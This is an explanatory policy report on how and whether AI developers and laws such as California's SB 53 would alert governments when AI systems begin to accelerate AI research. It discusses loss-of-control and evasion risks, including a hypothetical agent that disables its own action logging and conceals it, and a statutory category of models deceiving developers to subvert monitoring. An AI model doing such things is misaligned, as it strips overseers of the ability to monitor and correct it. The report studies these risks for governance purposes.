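# Notifying Governments When AI Systems Begin to Accelerate AI Research

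## What the threshold is and why a government would want to know

AI research automation is the use of AI systems for work that AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies, called safety frameworks, that describe which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do when those appear. Some of these frameworks treat research automation as a dangerous capability in itself. The automation threshold is the level of automation, or of the resulting acceleration in AI research, at which a framework calls for stronger precautions.

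Models that do much of the work of improving models can shorten the wait for the next generation, which may then do more of the work and shorten the wait again. Developers usually call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. An intelligence explosion is the period of sharply accelerating progress that might follow. A government that learned of the process only when the resulting products were released would have lost the months it had to prepare. This is why there is interest in notification, in which a developer tells a government body that it has crossed the threshold or expects to.

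### Research behind closed doors

An improvement to a model usually starts as an idea about its architecture, training data or training method. Someone writes the code, trains a small model, measures the result and decides whether the idea is worth testing in a larger run. AI systems can take over these steps one at a time. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* summarises an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that models already assist with experiments, algorithms and coding, and that he expects future systems increasingly to "drive their own development".

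OpenAI counts three days of work by AI agents for every day of work by its human researchers, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). This ratio measures the volume of work rather than how much faster the models improve. The work that people still do may limit that speed. OpenAI distinguishes heavy use of agents from full recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote, "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today."

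Nearly all of this happens in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without any public release. AI research needs the company's private code, unpublished methods and computing clusters, and staff get a new model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying out a rule that keeps a new frontier model away from research on its successor for 14 days after training ends. The rule would be pointless unless models otherwise started working on their successors almost immediately.

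Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders depend on what the company chooses, or is legally required, to disclose about an internal one. Developers accept that a model can pose risks before release. Google DeepMind (2025) used to review its safety cases (detailed analyses showing how it has reduced risks to a manageable level) before external launches, and has extended the practice to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research capabilities. A government that examines models only at release would miss the period of internal use, which matters most for detecting when AI begins to accelerate AI research.

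### Anthropic's definition

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, gives the fullest definition of the threshold. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

Anthropic would pass the substitution test if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Because the test concerns ability, Anthropic could pass it while still employing all of these researchers, and with models that cost four times as much as the people.

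The acceleration test concerns results. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's claim that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as last year, but this is a different comparison because last year's models may already have been helping. It must also be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

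"Double the rate of progress" is easy to misread, and Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying the two gains gives a 9-fold "effective scale-up". At double the rate, one year brings the progress of two normal years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold, because the gains compound.

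Nor does it mean that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic (2026) clarified this point in April, after readers noted that the earlier wording could bear either meaning. The same numbers show how far apart the two are. Let AI tools double researchers' output, and assume generously that algorithmic progress doubles in step, while computing power grows as before:

| Year | Growth in computing power | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective scale-up | Rate compared with normal |
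|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithmic progress at twice its normal rate | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Overall progress at twice its normal rate | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

If computing power stays on its usual path, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its normal rate for overall progress to double. Even the middle row is optimistic, because doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress, as Anthropic notes in the same footnote. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to test it. So a company could truthfully report that AI had doubled or tripled its staff's productivity and still be well short of the threshold.

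The July revision also settled an ambiguity that matters to governments. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to its old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the observed rate has not changed. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the trend might simply continue if the two effects kept cancelling out. That is defensible in a test for the onset of runaway self-improvement, but it makes the test weaker at detecting a dangerous lead. A rival facing the same shortage without comparable AI tools would fall behind, and the test would not detect the growing gap.

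Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has revised it repeatedly. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It has rewritten the definition three times in 2026. Version 3.4 does not include the entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says there that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. If a duty to notify relied on a developer's own threshold, the point at which it applied would change whenever the developer revised that threshold.

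### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can carry out fully automated AI research. The leading indicator of Critical is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. The company requires stronger security at High and would halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

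Anthropic's threshold falls between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. High is the kind of productivity measure that Anthropic ruled out, and a developer could reach it with little change in the overall rate of progress. The lagging indicator for Critical is progress at five times the 2024 pace, so a company whose progress had merely doubled might meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's wording may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI was still classifying a model under it in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September.

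Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes Critical Capability Levels as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. Version 3.1 keeps a set of these levels for machine learning research and development, in the same section as misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new version also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical.

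Many developers have no such threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Six covered automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but METR did not list automated AI research among the threats they covered. If governments relied on companies' own thresholds, they would get no notice from those two, however fast their research became.

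### What a large lead could upset

OpenAI ties its Critical level to a loss of oversight, in which capabilities and risks could emerge faster than the company's practices could catch them, including risks to human control of the system. Anthropic adds a reason that concerns governments more directly. It lists AI research, along with energy, robotics and weapons development, among the fields where sudden advances might bring "threats to international security" or "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic puts AI research first in its testing, partly because acceleration there could make the other threats develop very quickly as well.

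A destabilizing lead is a capability advantage, held by one company or state, that is large enough to upset the balance of power before others can respond. Anthropic's numbers illustrate how such a lead might grow if two developers start level and one progresses at the normal rate while the other progresses twice as fast. After a year, the faster developer is ahead by a factor of 9 in effective scale, equal to a year of ordinary progress, and after two years by a factor of 81. This assumes the rate stays doubled, but Anthropic's definition requires signs that it will keep rising.

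However, a state gains power from greater effective scale only if it turns better models into weapons, intelligence or industrial output. Those models may shorten the time that factories and field trials take, but they can't eliminate it. Rivals can also copy methods or steal a model. How quickly a research lead would become a strategic one is disputed, and nobody has measured it.

In one form, the lead belongs to a state. A company crosses the threshold, its home country gains access to capabilities that other countries lack, and those countries must decide how to respond while the gap widens. Notification is not well suited to this case, because a confidential message to the home government leaves all other governments uninformed, and the home government has the most to gain from letting the research continue. It could still use the time gained to guard the model against theft, or to reassure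 other states before they act on rumour.

The other kind of lead is a company's lead over its own government. Officials normally assume that they can buy, test or at least understand what a domestic firm has built. That assumption fails if the firm keeps its best models internal and they improve quickly, and the government may then be defending its networks and drafting its rules on the basis of public models that are a generation or more behind. Anthropic does not name this danger in its policy. It comes closest when it recommends controls on internal use that would bind insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Elsewhere it addresses a lead over competitors, and commits to delaying development if it has a model past the threshold, has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether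 those conditions hold. Notification has a different weakness here, because the government would depend on a warning from the same company whose power it would want to check.

### How the news could reach a government

Notification is one of four routes, which differ in what triggers them and who controls the content. An event triggers a notification, which the developer sends to a government body and can keep confidential, allowing it to be early and frank. But this depends on the developer recognising the event, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer failed to send a notification or there was no event to report.

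A government receives periodic reports whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold, so officials can tell when one is missing. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if a developer crosses a threshold the week after one report, officials may not learn of it until the next.

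Publication informs rival states at the same time as the home government. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It will also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose risks from automated research, or from misalignment in high-stakes settings, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. An event triggers that analysis, as it would a notification, but the analysis is still public. The company may also redact its risk reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, which could remove the passages that matter most to a security official.

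In an inspection, someone from outside the company checks whether the threshold has been crossed. The version now under discussion is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that such evaluators should have access like that of employees, and that his company has begun working with some. An evaluator might notice a crossing that the company had missed or chosen to ignore. But this would inform the government only if the evaluator were a public official or had a right or duty to pass findings on.

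Of the four, notification requires the least from a government, which needs only an address and someone to read the message. Its usefulness depends on how far the acceleration has gone when the message arrives and on what officials have the legal authority to do about it.

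## What AI developers have promised to tell governments

In 2025 Anthropic promised to notify the US government when one of its models needed stronger protections, and the promise covered AI research automation. The company dropped this promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The other leading developers made no promise as direct in their 2025 frameworks, though Google DeepMind said that it aimed to inform authorities in narrower circumstances. Developers mostly promise to publish information, so officials would learn that a model had crossed a threshold at the same time as the public.

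### The notice that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company, in one sentence, to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard was a set of security and deployment measures, stricter at each level. ASL-2 was the default for all of Anthropic's models when the policy took effect in May 2025.

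That sentence covered AI research through Anthropic's research thresholds, although it did not mention the subject. At the lower threshold, the automation of entry-level research, the company required ASL-3 security. At the upper threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, it required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to prevent theft by states. Both requirements exceeded ASL-2, so Anthropic would have had to notify the government if a model reached either threshold.

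Anthropic could also have had to give notice before a model crossed a threshold. If its tests failed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

A footnote covered models that Anthropic chose not to release publicly but continued to train or use in limited deployments. For these, the company expected to "likely instead share evaluation details" with a US government entity. This was more a forecast than a promise, but it concerned the models that officials would otherwise know least about.

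Anthropic did not name an agency, set a deadline or specify what the notice would contain. The trigger also did not distinguish research automation from other risks. Anthropic already applies ASL-3 protections to its most powerful models because they could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. An official told that a new model needed more than ASL-2 protections could not have known from that alone whether the model had also begun to automate research.

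On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no lower research threshold, no government notice and no footnote about sharing evaluation details. Anthropic therefore removed the notice while it was struggling to say which side of a threshold its models were on, though the timing does not prove that this difficulty led to the removal.

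Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. This reasoning explains why it would give up a promise to stop, since a developer that stops alone is at a disadvantage, but not why it would give up a promise to tell the government, which a company can keep whatever its competitors do.

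The change may have a more mundane explanation. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid and decided to stop defining future safeguards by ASL, so a notice that depended on ASL-2 needed new wording anyway. But the company could have tied the notice to the new thresholds. In its changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons. It does not mention the notice in that post or in its log of policy updates.

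### What Anthropic publishes now

The company has revised the policy four times since the rewrite without restoring the notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest, names no government body that would be told about research automation, even in its appendices and changelog. It makes no promise for research automation to match the one it makes for weapons, which is that if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would identify the most worrying routes to an attack, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with policymakers.

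Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, along with internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

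The timetable allows a long delay before a development is reported. A report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic may include later developments but doesn't promise to. For example, if the coverage date is 1 January and the report is published on 31 January, Anthropic could leave out a conclusion it reached on 2 January that its rate of progress had doubled. The next report would not be due until the end of July.

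Anthropic's separate promise to publish an analysis within 30 days would close most of that gap in some cases. But that deadline depends on a judgement about the risks of one model, whereas the acceleration test in Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress. Anthropic might speed up its research by giving more computing power and better tools to models it has already analysed, and it is unclear whether the 30-day deadline would then apply.

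Even a new model may start improving its successor before the public learns of it, because the analysis isn't due for 30 days. If the company deployed a model for other internal purposes and identified the greater risk on the first day of its 14-day wait, the model could have been improving its successor for 16 days by the time the analysis was due. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. With a wait that long, the analysis would come out before the model started improving its successor.

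A Risk Report must have an outside review if it covers a model past the automation threshold and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy) can judge the redactions to be that heavy. A lightly redacted report on the same model would not need a review, though the Trust can ask for one.

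The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of its reasoning and whether its public redactions were justified. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and may not have a financial interest in the company. They can criticise Anthropic openly but must not disclose confidential information, including matters of national security. Anthropic provides no way for a reviewer to take an alarming redacted passage to a government.

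At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, which contains the company's most sensitive risk analysis, but the policy does not require the company to show it to any public official.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. None of them is to notify a government when AI systems cross a threshold for accelerating AI research, although Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added two policy goals to the list. It aims to publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators by 15 December, and a framework for targeting the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. For the second goal, it may instead publish an explanation of why it decided against a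 proposal.

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft bill would give independent evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list does not include research automation, so evaluators would not have to report a company that crossed that threshold.

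### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other developers

In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. The clause named no government recipient. It tied disclosure to release, so a model that reached High or Critical for AI self-improvement while still internal would not have triggered it. The framework is being rewritten, and the next version may differ.

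In the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a Critical Capability Level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The information might include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The clause could apply to research automation because the framework had Critical Capability Levels for machine learning research.

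Google DeepMind's clause has much narrower conditions than Anthropic's old one. Anthropic would have given notice if a model needed stronger safeguards, even if they were already in place. Google DeepMind would consider giving notice only if it judged that the risk remained unmitigated, which would mean admitting that its safeguards had failed. It would also have to regard faster research as a risk to public safety, although the more immediate effect might be on the balance of power. Even then, the clause commits the company only to "aim to" share information, so it could share nothing. The company has since issued at least two new versions of the framework, so the clause needs checking against the current text.

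Microsoft and Amazon covered automated AI research in their 2025 frameworks, but directed their disclosures to the public. Microsoft said in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it would publish information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* tied publication to a model's launch. Neither arrangement would give governments an early private warning about a system used only inside the company.

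Meta and xAI set no threshold for research automation, so they had nothing that would trigger a disclosure about it. xAI did, however, make the most urgent promise of any developer to contact the authorities. Its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* said that if xAI learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control, it would immediately notify relevant law enforcement agencies. This suits an emergency such as an attack in progress, but a steady increase in the speed of research may not look like an imminent threat on any particular day, and the police are not an obvious agency to notify about it.

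### Promises made together, or directly to governments

All seven of these companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments. If details were too sensitive or commercially valuable to publish, they agreed to share them with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appointed, "as appropriate".

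This commitment is the closest thing to a common rule on informing governments, and its advantage over publication is that it covers material companies leave out of public reports. But it concerns how a company implements its framework, and does not require the company to report that a particular model has crossed a threshold. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so a company with none for research automation has nothing to share about it. The commitments also leave open what counts as a home government, which is unclear for a company like Google DeepMind that has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

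Testing agreements let officials examine a model themselves, which is more useful than relying on the company's description of it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, access to major new models before and after public release. The US institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Their tests covered software and AI development, so government testers have already measured some of the skills that research automation requires.

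A test of this kind can show that a model is good at research tasks, but it cannot by itself show how fast the company's research is moving. That also depends on how many copies of the model the company runs, how much computing power it gives them and what its staff still have to do. If access is tied to a planned release, testers may also first see a model months after the company began using it internally, or never see it if the company keeps it private. Anthropic's old footnote about sharing evaluation details was meant to address this gap.

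The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

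These measures might help a company notice a crossing, and an auditor could make one harder to hide. But an auditor or board committee reports to the government only if someone gives it that task, and none of the measures in these accounts does that. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, which would at least give companies a person to call but would not require them to call.

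The table compares the promises. The entries for companies other than Anthropic describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Promise | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Firmness | Does it cover AI research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (withdrawn) | Model needs more than ASL-2 protections | A "relevant" US government entity | None | "Will notify" | Yes, at both research thresholds |
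| Anthropic, version 3.4: Risk Report | Calendar | Public; fuller versions for staff, board and Trust | Every 3–6 months | "Will publish", with redactions | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: separate analysis | Finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk | Public | 30 days from the finding | "Will publish" | Yes, if the finding concerns a particular model |
| OpenAI | Major deployment | Public | None | Will release, with redactions | Only once OpenAI deploys the model |
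| Google DeepMind | Critical level reached, with unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Appropriate government authorities | None | "Aim to share" | Yes, if those conditions hold |
| Microsoft | Assessment of a frontier model | Public | None | Will publish, with limits | Yes, but without notice to a government |
| Amazon | Launch of a frontier model | Public | At launch | Will publish | Yes, but without notice to a government |
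| Meta | None for research automation | None | None | No promise | No |
| xAI | Imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Law enforcement | Immediately | "Would notify" | Only if it produces such a threat |
| Seoul commitments | Information unsuitable for publication | Trusted actors, including home governments | None | "As appropriate" | Only if the company's framework does |
| 2024 US testing agreements | Major new model | US institute, now CAISI | Before and after release | Voluntary agreement | Tests can cover skills, but not the company's pace |
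| White House Accord | None reported | External auditor and board committee | None reported | Voluntary | Not among the reported measures |

No promise in the table requires a developer to notify a government by a set deadline under a condition that research automation would clearly meet. Anthropic's withdrawn clause required notifying a government under such a condition but set no deadline.

### When a company drops a promise

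A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise by changing the document that contains it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. No government has to agree. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to publish a new version before the changes took effect, but it may now publish on the same day. A government official relying on a promise could therefore learn of its withdrawal on the day it takes effect.

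Anthropic's own checks offer little protection against this. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer would have no reason to report a missing government notice, because the current policy does not require one. If an employee reported that Anthropic had broken a promise still in force, and the report proved correct and involved a material safety risk, the company would have to tell its board. It says only that it "may" tell the public.

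The main remaining consequence of dropping a commitment is public criticism, which depends on someone noticing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Critics noticed when the company abandoned unilateral commitments of that kind, and Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints that the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. His list does not mention the dropped commitment to notify the government, which was a single sentence near the end of the old policy.

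Companies can also weaken a promise in practice without changing its wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees. The blogger thezvi welcomes what they have done but argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The same concern could weaken a promise to notify a government, since the details that make a notice useful may be the ones a company most wants to keep secret.

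Legal duties are harder to withdraw than voluntary promises, but the two need not match. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a framework, which is separate from its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to thezvi, Calvin complains that the legally required framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's most detailed promises about internal models are in the voluntary policy, which it can change on its own.

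## What the law requires developers to report

None of the main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, requires a developer to report that AI has begun to accelerate its research. The reports they do require mainly cover the risk of mass casualties, certain incidents and the computing power used in training. Officials could learn of an acceleration from one of these reports, but that depends largely on how the developer has chosen to assess its own models.

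California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deserves the closest reading because it has been in force since 1 January 2026 and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

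Neither test depends on whether the developer has released the model, so the law also covers models deployed only internally. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027.

The revenue test leaves a gap, because only large frontier developers have to send California summaries of the risks from internal use. A start-up that raised billions from investors and used its models for AI research but sold nothing would not have to send any, however fast its research went. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but a company without sales would have fallen below that too.

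The computing test will become less reliable if research accelerates. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. A developer could then use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations this year. For overall progress to double while computing power grew as usual, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in a year, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would then be enough. The leading company's models would probably stay above the threshold because it would put its computing power into larger runs, but models from companies that copied its methods might fall below it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

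### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the reporting duties rest on the term "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

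- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

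A destabilizing lead would mostly fall outside this definition. Suppose a company's research accelerates until its internal models are two generations ahead of everyone else's. Rival firms lose most of their market value, foreign governments feel threatened, and the company can bargain with its own government on new terms. No single incident has caused 50 casualties, and shareholders' losses don't count. If the federal government then lawfully used the models to gain an advantage abroad, the law would also exclude the risk from that use.

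Developers may also use the term "catastrophic risk" differently from the statute, as Anthropic says it does. So if Anthropic concluded under its voluntary policy that automated research posed a catastrophic risk in its own sense, it would not automatically have to report that assessment to California.

### The summary of risks from internal use

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. This is the provision most likely to alert the state to an acceleration in AI research, because it covers models that the public may never see.

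The summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, and the California Legislature set no maximum interval. The state attorney general could presumably argue in court that a yearly schedule was unreasonable. A six-month schedule would be harder to challenge, especially if the developer already published its risk reports every six months.

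The statute does not list what the summary must contain. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the agency's reporting portal, repeats the statute's wording on timing but does not list the contents either. A company might well comply by submitting a few paragraphs to report that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low.

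A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, which limits how much it could leave out. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that misled Cal OES about how fast its research was moving would break the rule only if doing so also misled the agency about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its own published framework.

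In the comments on a forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that this rule encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another, tlevin, replied that they cannot avoid it entirely, since the law makes them publish a framework and summaries of their assessments of specific models. That reply is stronger for released models, because SB 53 requires no public report on a model that stays inside the company. A developer that preferred to say little about such a model would have to discuss its risks only in a confidential summary that it writes itself.

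The duty also applies only to "any assessment" that exists, and the law only indirectly requires developers to make one. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, and reviewing assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Since the developer writes the framework, it largely decides which internal models to assess, when, and for what.

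An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use risk assessments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this requirement as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns. Developers submit confidential summaries instead. The law does not require companies to be more candid in private, and outside experts cannot read the assessments and point out what is missing.

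### Whether accelerated research is reportable in itself

SB 53 does not mention the automation of AI research or the rate of progress. The committee's analysis did raise the idea, noting that a sufficiently advanced system "could even be tasked with creating its own successor". It also listed the concentration of AI research and development among the systemic risks. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But the law's reporting duties depend on incidents and on assessments of catastrophic risk, and a new capability alone does not trigger them.

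An acceleration therefore becomes reportable only if the developer has assessed a listed risk that involves it. The definition could include such a risk, because it covers the "development" and "use" of a frontier model and does not explicitly require the model in use to be the one that later causes the harm. If a developer used one model to design a successor that might evade control and kill more than 50 people, the use of the earlier model could materially contribute to those deaths. A developer that had assessed this chain of events would have to summarise its conclusions for Cal OES. However, it might argue that the risk was not yet foreseeable and material, because nobody could know how the successor would behave before it existed.

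Two companies with identical research could therefore have to report different things to California. If Company A treats automated research as a possible route to loss of control and assesses that risk when its progress doubles, it must include the result in its next summary. Company B sees the same doubling as a productivity gain and makes no assessment, so it has nothing to summarise and has broken no rule unless its own framework required an assessment.

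A developer can take on further legal obligations through its statutory framework, which must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer included its automation threshold in the framework and promised to test each internal model against it, failing to run the tests would violate SB 53. A promise in the framework to notify Cal OES when a model crosses the threshold would also be enforceable. The developer could still withdraw that promise by amending the framework, and would have up to 30 days to publish the amended version with a justification.

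### Incidents that developers must report within days

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The California Legislature defined these as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
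- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list does not include a doubling of the rate of progress. The clause on deception is the most likely to matter during automated research, since it requires no injury. For example, an agent running training experiments might disable the software that logs its actions because logging slows the experiments down, and then hide that it had done so. The developer would have to judge whether this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and would not report the incident if it decided that the agent had taken a harmless shortcut.

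If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that was rapidly improving its successors, the theft could give a rival state the lead. But under SB 53's clause on model weights, it would not be a critical safety incident if it injured no one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

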